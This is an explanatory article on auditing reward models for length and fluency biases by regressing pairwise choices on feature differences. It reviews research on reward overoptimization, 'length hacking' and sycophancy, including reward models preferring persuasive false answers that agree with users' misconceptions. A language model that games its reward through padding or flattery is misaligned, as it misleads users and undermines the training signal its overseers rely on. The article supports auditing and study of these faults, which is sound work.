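# Auditing reward models for length and fluency biases by breaking pairwise choices into feature weights

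## How pairwise choices are broken down into feature weights

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is meant to measure quality, such as correctness or usefulness, but it also varies with surface features, which are measurable properties of an answer's presentation such as length, bold text and fluency (how well-formed and easy to read it is). An auditor who suspects a bias wants to know how strongly each feature affects the score, and whether it should. Auditors usually measure the strength with a pairwise-choice decomposition, a regression that uses the differences between two answers to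 explain which one won, or by how many points.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes how engineers usually build a reward model. They take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a judge chose. For each pair the model scores both answers, and the training loss is

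$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers. The loss uses the judge's choice but not the reasons for it. If judges mostly chose the longer answer, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, whether or not the judges cared about length.

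Errors that look small on a test set can grow once a language model is optimized against the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this growth in an artificial setting. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,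 a measure of how far the optimized output has moved from the original model's output. The curves show departure from a stand-in for human judgment, but the researchers could measure that stand-in's scores as often as they liked.

The fall in the true score is evidence about the kind of error in the proxy score. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, selecting answers with high proxy scores would select partly for merit and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about the distributions, the true score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, but by less. They saw it drop, so either the noise had a different distribution or the error was more systematic than noise. Rewarding length would be a systematic error of this sort, since a language model can keep adding words long after they have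 stopped helping.

*On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists "length hacking" among the most common patterns: the language model learns to write long answers because the reward model favors them. Another chapter of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), distinguishes this kind of over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized language model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Newer designs still have this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses generative reward models, which write out reasoning before they judge. The reasoning versions beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but the advantage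 shrank and often reversed once researchers optimized a language model against them. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore poorly predicts how a reward model will behave in use, which is a reason to examine which features of an answer affect its score.

### From a free score to a weighted sum

The formula inside the training loss is much older than language models. R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published it in the journal *Biometrika* in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare objects two at a time. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, later named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as its main areas of application. Each object has a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

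$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a score, so write each one as an exponential, p = eʳ, where r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of A's score gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model in the form that reward modeling uses. The difference between the scores is the log-odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to its probability of losing. The probabilities depend only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

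*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices follow this curve. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that an annotator perceives that value with a personal error and picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the annotator's two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has nearly the same shape, so the choice between the two is largely one of convenience. In both models the randomness comes from the annotator's errors, which will matter when human weights are compared with reward-model weights.

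Sun and colleagues also point out that preference data for training contains too few comparisons to estimate a separate strength for every answer. Each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. By contrast, in a public arena where people vote on language models, 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty to estimate one strength per model. Even if those estimates were possible for answers, a table of them would have no entry for an answer that no one had yet compared.

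The score can instead be computed from properties of the answer. A. Springall did this in 1973 by making the logarithm of an object's strength a weighted sum of measured variables, according to the entry *Bradley-Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Economists reached the same form from the theory of consumer choice, and the founding paper was McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he built on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and that he wanted choice probabilities to depend on the attributes of each option, such as its cost. One early use was predicting how many people would ride public transport.

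For answers to a prompt, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the features of an answer and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, and set r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,(x_{kA} - x_{kB})\Big).$$

The decomposition is a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences in features between answers A and B. A feature's weight is the coefficient on its difference. It gives the change in the log-odds that A is chosen when A gains one unit of the feature relative to B and the other features in the regression are held fixed. The decomposition turns scores into choices with the same formula as a neural reward model, but it computes those scores from a handful of named features, whereas the neural model uses the whole text and billions of parameters.

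McFadden's (1976) survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* describes several useful properties of these methods. The features may be complicated functions of the raw data, so an analyst who thinks that the hundredth word matters more than the thousandth can use the logarithm of length instead of length itself. The likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can easily find the best-fitting weights, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. The basic formula values a feature the same way in both options. Adding a constant to the sum breaks that symmetry, and in preference data the constant would measure any advantage for the answer that the judge saw first. Any property of the prompt alone is the same for A and B and so drops out, but the analyst can still let a weight differ between kinds of prompt, for instance by estimating one length weight for coding questions and another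 for requests for advice.

As an invented example, suppose the weights estimated from human choices are 0.4 per 100 tokens of length (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and 0.5 for fluency. The fluency difference is +1 if A reads better and −1 if B does. Answer A is 200 tokens longer than B but less fluent. Length adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to A's log-odds of winning and fluency subtracts 0.5, which leaves 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is 0.574, so A wins about 57% of the time. If A were as short as B, its log-odds would be −0.5 and it would win about 38% of the time. With these weights, 125 extra tokens make up for being the less fluent answer, because 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5.

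### The audit

An auditor runs the same regression twice on one audit set, the prompts and answers used to examine the reward model.

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human choice for each pair.
2. Measure every feature on both answers and subtract B's value from A's.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the human choices on these differences. Its weights estimate what people reward.
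4. Score both answers with the reward model and subtract to obtain the reward gap. Regress the gap on the same feature differences, by ordinary least squares. These weights estimate what the reward model has learned to reward.
5. Compare the two sets of weights, feature by feature.

The reward gap carries more information than a vote because it measures how much higher one answer scores than the other. Step 4 also needs no new labels, so an auditor can run it on far more pairs than people have judged. The weights in both regressions describe this audit set and may differ on another.

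A simpler procedure would examine one feature at a time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, computes structured features for the chosen and rejected answers in a public preference dataset, and checks for bias by correlating each feature with the reward score. These correlations are quick to compute but hard to interpret when the features are correlated with each other. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, so the scores of a reward model that responds only to length would still correlate with bold text. A regression that includes both features estimates how much bold text adds among answers of equal length.

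Regression weights can also mislead when features are correlated. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fits a logistic regression to language models' choices between items such as names and numbers, and compares the weights with the raw win rates of items with each feature. The raw figures were sometimes larger than the regression's and sometimes smaller. The paper explains that other preferences dilute a raw win rate, while a regression can move weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts the choices better. An auditor who lists word count, sentence count and paragraph count as three features may therefore find a modest weight on each and overlook a large total reward for length. Reporting their joint effect, or keeping only one of them, is safer.

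The size of a weight depends on the feature's units. A weight of 0.4 per 100 tokens is the same as 0.004 per token, and comparing either with a fluency weight requires knowing how much answers differ in length. Analysts often divide each feature difference by its standard deviation, so that a weight refers to a typical difference between two answers. They must then use the same divisor for each feature in both regressions.

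Two other studies compare named features with preferences in different ways. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds a transparent reward from length, repetition and relevance to the question, trains a language model on it, and checks whether a learned reward model's scores rise along with it. If they do, the transparent features account for much of what the learned model rewards. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) estimates how much each factor in a list drives the preferences of humans and of language models, and reports that the language models matched human preferences more closely when they judged texts than when they wrote them. That result concerns language models acting as judges, so it does not carry over to reward models that give a numerical score, but the audit uses the same design of explaining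 two sets of preferences with one list of features.

### Putting the two sets of weights on one scale

Suppose the reward-gap regression in the example returns 0.9 points per 100 tokens and 0.6 points for the more fluent answer. The human weights were 0.4 and 0.5. These numbers don't show that the reward model weights length more than twice as heavily as people do, because the 0.9 is in reward points and the 0.4 is in log-odds.

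Reward points are not a fixed unit. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model is just as useful for picking the best answer after any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so that use doesn't determine their scale. Multiplying every score by ten makes every weight in the reward-gap regression ten times larger without changing the ranking of answers. In principle, the training loss ties score differences to log-odds, but departures from this are common. Lambert mentions that the developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin inside the loss when annotators strongly preferred one answer, which stretches the gaps. Before comparing reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting language model averaged zero, and also rescaled them.

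The weights from a logistic regression are measured in log-odds, and their size depends on a hidden scale. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that each weight appears in the formula only as a product with a scale parameter. The data can determine this product but not its two parts, however many pairs there are, so the scale is not identified in the statistical sense. Software sets the scale to 1 and reports the product as the weight.

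The scale of the weights depends on how much noise there is in the choices. In this model, a judge chooses A whenever the weighted sum of feature differences plus a random disturbance is above zero. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the disturbance at 3.29, that of the standard logistic distribution. If the true standard deviation is σ times the assumed one, the regression returns each weight divided by σ. The disturbance includes every influence on the choice that is missing from the feature list, so a shorter list means more noise and smaller weights.

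In *Logistic Regression*, Mood shows how large the shrinkage can be. She generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 10,000 cases each, in which two unrelated variables affected a yes-or-no outcome and the first had a true weight of 1.00. With both variables in the regression, the first variable's estimated weight was 1.00. With the second left out, the estimate fell to 0.95 when the omitted weight was 0.5, to 0.84 when it was 1 and to 0.61 when it was 2. In the audit, the first variable could be length and the second humor. If judges care a great deal about humor and the regression omits it, they will appear to care less about length than they do, even if funny answers are no longer than dull ones.

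In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, adding or dropping an unrelated variable leaves the other weights unchanged, as Norton (2012) demonstrates with similar artificial data in *Log Odds and Ends*. Leaving such a variable out of the audit's feature list therefore shrinks the human weights but not the reward-gap weights. The same problem affects comparisons between groups of people. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) recounts Allison's 1999 warning that two groups can appear to respond differently to a variable merely because one has more unexplained variation. For example, hurried and careful annotators could value length equally and still produce different length weights.

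None of this changes the ratios between weights within one regression. Multiplying both human weights in the example by 0.61 reduces them to 0.24 and 0.31, but it still takes 125 tokens to offset the fluency deficit. Mood notes more generally that unrelated omitted variables don't change the direction of an effect or the relative size of effects within a model. For the reward model in the example, 67 tokens offset the same deficit (0.6 divided by 0.9, times 100), so each added token makes up for nearly twice as much lost fluency as it does with people. The ratio can't show whether the reward model gives too much weight to length or too little to fluency.

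An auditor can also convert the reward gaps into simulated choices and fit the same logistic regression twice, once to the simulated choices and once to the human ones, using the same pairs and features. One conversion method always picks the answer with the higher score. Gao and colleagues used it to make 100,000 synthetic comparisons from their gold model, after finding that random draws gave noisier results. With this method, the winner depends only on the sign of the gap, so the arbitrary unit of the scores has no effect. The other method draws the winner at random, with A winning with probability σ(gap). This preserves the difference between a narrow lead and a wide one, but the results depend on the unit, since multiplying all scores by ten would make the draws nearly certain.

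The first conversion, in which the higher score always wins, inflates the reward model's weights relative to human ones because it leaves out the inconsistency found in annotators' choices. Even a reward model that had learned the average person's values perfectly would show larger weights than the people it learned from on every feature, though the ratios between its weights would be right. In the extreme case where the listed features explained the score completely, they would predict every simulated choice without error, and the fitted weights would grow without bound.

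Random draws avoid this if the auditor first puts the reward gaps on a sensible scale. Gao and colleagues had a related problem. Their labels always favored the higher-scoring response, which left the proxies miscalibrated, so they rescaled each proxy's scores to fit a set of probabilistic labels. An auditor can similarly find the single multiplier that makes σ(multiplier × gap) best predict the human choices, preferably on pairs not otherwise used in the audit, and then simulate choices from the rescaled gaps. Drawing many times per pair removes most of the added noise. A reward model that had captured human values would then show the same weights as people, up to sampling error. One that tracks human choices poorly will receive a small multiplier and therefore small weights on every feature, so the ratios between weights are worth reporting whichever conversion the auditor picks.

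Norton recommends reporting effects on probability instead of raw logistic weights. In his artificial data, adding two unrelated variables to a probit model (a close relative of the logistic one) raised one variable's weight from 0.11 to 0.50, while its estimated effect on the probability of the outcome barely changed. An audit can likewise report how many percentage points 100 extra tokens add to an answer's chance of winning, averaged over the pairs. This estimate should stay largely stable when features are added to or removed from a model of the same choices. It is still not comparable between a noisy judge and a noiseless one, because the noiseless judge's probabilities really are more sensitive to the features, so it works best with rescaled random draws. Norton also found that the effects were not stable for highly skewed variables. Token counts can be heavily skewed, which is another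 reason to enter length as a logarithm.

### Dependence and error

A well-measured weight for length shows whether the score goes up with length among answers that match on the other listed features. Deciding whether that dependence is a mistake requires a standard from outside the regression. A length bias is a reward for length beyond what the added length contributes to quality. If a user asks for ten causes of the First World War, an answer with ten causes will be longer than an answer with four, and a reward model should score it higher. The same goes for fluency. An explanation deserves a lower score when garbled grammar makes it impossible to follow, but a false statement deserves no credit for being smoothly written.

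The weights from human choices are one possible standard for judging a reward model. If the model's length weight is well above the human one on a common scale, training has amplified a pattern in the data or the pattern came from elsewhere, which is a fault if the purpose was to reproduce human choices. Matching weights do not show that the model is free of length bias, because people who skim two long answers may choose the longer one for looking thorough, and a model that learned from their choices will have the same bias. To call the human weight itself an error, an auditor needs a measure of quality that does not depend on those quick choices, such as a fact check or a test of whether a program runs.

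Confounding complicates both questions, because a feature's weight can include the effect of something else that varies with it. Unlike the missing influence in Mood's simulation, which was unrelated to the listed features and only shrank their weights, a confounder is correlated with a listed feature. For example, longer answers often contain more correct information, and if the regression has no measure of correctness, the weight on length will include the effect of correctness. That weight may then be too large, or too small if the longer answers happen to be less correct. Adding more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

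## What helpfulness labels reward: named features and discovered features

The best-known regression of human preferences on named features comes from research on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preference data encourages this behavior. They used the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They focused mainly on whether answers match the user's beliefs, but their features also include grammar, conciseness and quality of writing.

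### The regression

Claude 2, one of Anthropic's language models, brainstormed candidate features, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings. The appendix lists 24 features and the main text counts 23, probably because it reports two of them together. OpenAI's GPT-4 then read 15,000 randomly sampled pairs, each with its conversation, and answered one question per feature, such as which answer is more grammatically sound. The prompt told it to consider a tie. Each feature difference φ was therefore +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if B had more, and 0 for a tie. The model is

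$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i \sim \text{Laplace}(0,\ 0.01).$$

The left-hand formula is the logistic feature model from the previous section, with these coarse codes in place of measured differences. The right-hand formula makes the regression Bayesian by giving each weight α a prior distribution. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and its median is the estimate of the weight. A Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero, so it keeps weights near zero unless the data indicate otherwise. The researchers chose a scale of 0.01 because it gave the best predictions on held-out pairs.

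The logarithm of this prior falls by 100 for each unit of weight, and each pair that differs on a feature adds at most 0.25 to the curvature of the log-likelihood. As a rough estimate, the prior lowers a feature's weight by about 100 / (7,500 × 0.25), or 0.05, if the answers differ on that feature in half of the 15,000 pairs, and by about 0.27 if they differ in a tenth. A small weight can therefore mean that annotators cared little about a feature, or that the answers seldom differed on it.

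Sharma and colleagues report each effect as the probability that an answer wins when it has more of one feature and ties on all the others. The largest effects raise this probability from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. Greater conciseness, better grammar and better writing therefore each changed an answer's chances by no more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. Small weights can still add up, so an answer that leads on ten features with weights of 0.1 each has log-odds of 1.0 and wins 73% of the time.

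The study does not estimate a weight for length, because none of its 24 features is a word count. GPT-4 judged an answer concise if it used fewer unnecessary words and stayed on topic, so a long answer without padding could qualify. Two other features, "informative" and "rigorous" (defined partly as thorough and exhaustive), probably increase with length. If annotators simply liked longer answers, much of that preference would appear in the weights for these two features. The study measures fluency more directly, with separate questions about grammar, effective and interesting writing, and "reading age", meaning the use of rare and obscure words.

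### Overlapping features and missing ones

Two of the questions were about which answer agreed better with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, one covering those the user had stated and the other those the user had implied. An answer that agrees with one set usually agrees with the other, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights better than each weight separately. The weights had a posterior correlation of about −0.3, the strongest of any pair of features, so the paper gives only their combined effect.

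Combining them was reasonable, but it complicates the ranking. The belief-matching effect appears to be the sum of two weights, while "friendly", "polite" and "empathetic" are each ranked on a single weight. Combining those three into one warmth feature might have produced a higher rank too. Belief-matching's place among the strongest features therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the others.

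They also ran two sensitivity analyses. In one, they refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. The effects followed consistent trends, though some stability was guaranteed because any two of these subsets share four-fifths of their pairs. In the other, they removed one feature at a time and checked how far the remaining weights moved, which imitates an unmeasured confounder by hiding a feature whose influence is known. The weights shifted, but the trends held. Belief-matching remained among the most predictive features throughout, though authoritativeness (a confident, commanding style) was more predictive under some conditions.

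Removing a feature shows how the weights change when the missing influence resembles a listed feature. But word count could be more closely tied to informativeness and rigor than any listed feature is, in which case omitting it would distort the weights more than the test suggests. Adding the difference in word count to the regression would have resolved this with almost no extra work.

### What 71% accuracy establishes

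On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. Sharma and colleagues compare this with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, a figure from the paper that introduced the dataset. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is nearly 3 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's 24 answers evidently contain about as much information about the annotators' choices as the reward model extracted from the text.

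The reward model may still rely on different features. With these accuracies, the two predictors could disagree on as many as 57% of pairs, which would happen if they never made a mistake on the same pair. They could also agree on nearly every pair for different reasons. For example, if thorough answers are usually longer, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards thoroughness will mostly pick the same winners.

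### Errors in a language model's feature labels

Many of the questions GPT-4 answers, such as which answer is more relevant, informative, logically sound or well written, come close to asking which answer is better. Its labels for each pair may therefore all reflect one overall preference. If so, the regression would still predict human choices well, since GPT-4 and the annotators often prefer the same answers, but its weights would split that one preference across several features. Asking GPT-4 directly which answer is better, and comparing the accuracy of its choices with the regression's, would show how much the separate features contribute.

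Sharma and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong but don't consider this a significant problem, because the dataset is large. A large dataset averages out noise in the human choices, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by errors in the features. Suppose that judges reward only truthfulness, with a weight of 1, and that truthful answers tend to be more grammatical, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two features, each coded +1 or −1. With perfect labels, a linear regression would return weights of 1 for truthfulness and 0 for grammar. If the labelling model gets truthfulness backwards on a random 10% of pairs, the weights become 0.71 and 0.21. Grammar now seems to matter because it carries information about truthfulness that the faulty labels have lost.

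Random labeling errors move credit from features that are hard to judge to features that are easy to judge. This is a serious concern for an audit of surface features, since grammar and structure are easier to judge than truth. Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If GPT-4 tends to rate the more fluent answer as more truthful, its truthfulness labels will partly reflect fluency, and the truthfulness weight will include any reward for fluency.

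The researchers inspected the labels by hand and found that GPT-4 did the task well, but they give no rate of agreement. They also had Claude 2 label the features and got qualitatively similar results. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4 alone, but both models could be biased toward confident prose. An audit can reduce this problem by computing the features that can be computed, such as word counts and grammar errors, and having people label a sample of pairs for the rest.

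### Testing the reward model by optimization

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from the same helpfulness data. They didn't regress its scores on the features. They optimized answers against it and measured whether the answers became more sycophantic, using three tests:

- Feedback sycophancy is the change in how positively the model comments on a text when the user claims to like or dislike it.
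- Answer sycophancy is the change in the accuracy of the model's answers when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's false claim about who wrote a poem.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew to 32 in best-of-n sampling from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. For comparison, the researchers made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by putting a request for truthful responses before each conversation. Best-of-n sampling with the ordinary reward model gave consistently more sycophantic answers than with the non-sycophantic version.

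These mixed results don't show how much weight the reward model gives agreement, because optimization selects for everything the model rewards at once. If a model rewards both agreement and detail, and the sampled answers that correct the user happen to be more detailed, it may score those answers higher. Sycophancy would then fall even though the model rewards agreement, but it could rise with a different set of samples.

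A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The researchers grouped them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

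The 95% figure reflects several features at once. People wrote the brief corrections, which gave no further details, while the sycophantic answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a related reward model. The winning answers were therefore more elaborate and persuasive, as well as agreeing with the user. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison because the same language model wrote them, although the researchers describe no similar selection for them. The experiment shows that a polished false answer can beat a true one, but it doesn't separate the effect of polish from that of agreement.

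For each pair, five crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, so some of the reward model's errors may come from the limits of the people whose judgments it was trained on. In a final test, the reward model chose among 4,096 samples from a language model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful answer when one was available. So on about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

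A regression on the reward model's scores would have shown whether training had strengthened the preference for agreement relative to truth. GPT-4 had already labelled the 15,000 pairs, so the researchers needed only 30,000 scores to estimate the model's weight on each feature. They could then have compared the ratio of its belief-matching and truthfulness weights with the same ratio for people. The same regression would have produced weights for grammar, writing quality and conciseness. It should use pairs that were not in the reward model's training data, since the model may have memorized some of those choices. The misconception test would still be needed, because everyday pairs seldom include a falsehood chosen from thousands of attempts for its persuasiveness.

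### Whether the user was right

The belief-matching weight averages over users who were right, users who were wrong and users who were stating a taste. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. A language model labelled the validity of each claim a user made, then rated how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

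In 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5%, equally agreeable in 39.6% and less agreeable in 24.9%. That is a 10.6-point margin in favor of the more agreeable answer. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from the public platform Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

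Annotators in HH-RLHF favored agreement by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. Some of their results are still consistent with it. HH-RLHF annotators also favored agreement by 14.7 points on contested moral claims, and Chatbot Arena voters did so by 23.4 points on invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, however, the margin for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points.

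The study uses a different method from the earlier regression, so their numbers are not comparable. Its margins are raw differences, not adjusted for length, directness or anything else that might accompany agreement. If agreeable answers were also more helpful in other ways, the margins would be larger. But the study also checks whether rewarding agreement is an error, which can't be determined from a single weight. An auditor could easily combine the two methods by estimating one belief-matching weight for valid claims and another for invalid ones, with the other features still in the regression.

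Label quality is also better documented here. The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples and matched expert judgments on 92.9% of another 99. Two other grading models gave margins in the same direction.

### Letting the data propose the features

A list of features named in advance includes only those someone thought to ask about. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first finds features in the answers, then checks which of them predict the choices. It works in three steps.

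1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting B's numbers from A's gives a description of how the two differ, but one that people can't read. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any one pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature and a negative value that B has more.
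2. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose labels correlate best with the feature's values. They discard the feature if even this correlation is not statistically significant.
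3. A logistic regression predicts the human choice y from one feature at a time, together with the difference in word count.

The third step fits

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta),$$

where zⱼ is the value of feature j, βⱼ is its weight and ℓ_Δ is A's word count minus B's. Length is therefore controlled in all of the study's regressions, though only as a straight-line effect on the log-odds. The result tables don't list γ, so they show what annotators reward among answers of similar length and leave open how much they reward length itself. The control can also remove too much. A detailed explanation needs more words than a vague one, and the regression assigns any credit that follows the word count to length.

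Sharma and colleagues put all their features into one regression but leave out word count. Movva and colleagues include word count but test each feature separately, so the weight on one feature can absorb the effect of another. As a partial check, they ran a joint regression for each of five datasets using its ten strongest features, and 47 of the 50 remained significant.

The two studies also report effects on different scales. Movva and colleagues report the difference between response A's win rate when A has more of a feature and A's win rate when B has more. Sharma and colleagues report how far the win rate is from 50%, which is half that difference. Sharma's largest effect, 6 points, would be about 12 points on Movva's scale.

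Language-model errors affect the new method differently, because its regression uses the autoencoder's own values. A poor description by GPT-5 doesn't change a feature's weight, but it misinforms the reader about what the weight refers to. This can easily happen because, with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation over all features was 0.33, and on average 19.6 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. The researchers call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to look at the underlying examples. Simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings did worse. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation, yielded only 4.9 usable features out of 32.

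Three outside researchers rated all 47 significant features as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Annotators in Community Alignment had written reasons for some of their choices, and the method never used these reasons. An active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### How much of the preference signal the features recover

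Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. For five of the datasets, they compared predictions from the discovered features with those of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a predictor rates "A wins" as more likely for a pair that A won than for a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing divided by the reward model's.

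| Dataset | Source of the choices | Discovered features (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Votes by users of a public platform | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | Annotators discussing values and controversial topics | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | Upvotes on comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
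| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. The HH-RLHF result is surprising because GPT-4's answers about named features had predicted choices in the same dataset about as well as a large reward model. Differences between the studies could explain the contrast. GPT-4 read the conversation and could judge relevance and truthfulness, whereas the embeddings covered only the answers. The earlier study also used only the helpfulness portion of the dataset, while the later one used a training split in which some users make violent or illegal requests. A refusal is a good answer to those requests but a bad one to harmless requests, so a feature that ignores the request can't have the right weight for both. Adding prompt-answer interaction terms raised the AUC of the full embeddings on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which supports this explanation but closes little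 of the gap.

An audit that relied on the discovered features would therefore miss most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. The features' weights may still be accurate, but quality that no feature measures could have a large influence, which could bias the weights.

### What the discovered features show

Across datasets, annotators preferred direct, on-topic answers, and they preferred structured formatting to prose. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. In HH-RLHF, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points of win rate, and one that gave advice without first asking clarifying questions gained 7. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize uncertainty even when it is warranted.

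Little reward for length remained in HH-RLHF once word count was held fixed. A verbose, detailed answer gained 2 points and a terse one lost 1. In the Tulu 3 mixture, a short, minimal answer still lost 34 points with the control. Many such answers may have failed to do the task, or the straight-line control for word count may have fitted very short answers badly.

Fluency appears as a clear feature only in the Tulu 3 mixture, where coherent, fluent language raised the win rate by 43 points. Annotators of the other datasets may still have valued it. The autoencoder learns from differences between answers, so it can learn little about fluency if both answers in nearly every pair are fluent. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences" and the subset that predicts the choices its "expressed preferences".

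A finding from Community Alignment shows why a weight needs interpretation. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself. A user who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to use renewable-energy hosting. Even if these choices were reasonable, a reward model trained on them might mistakenly penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

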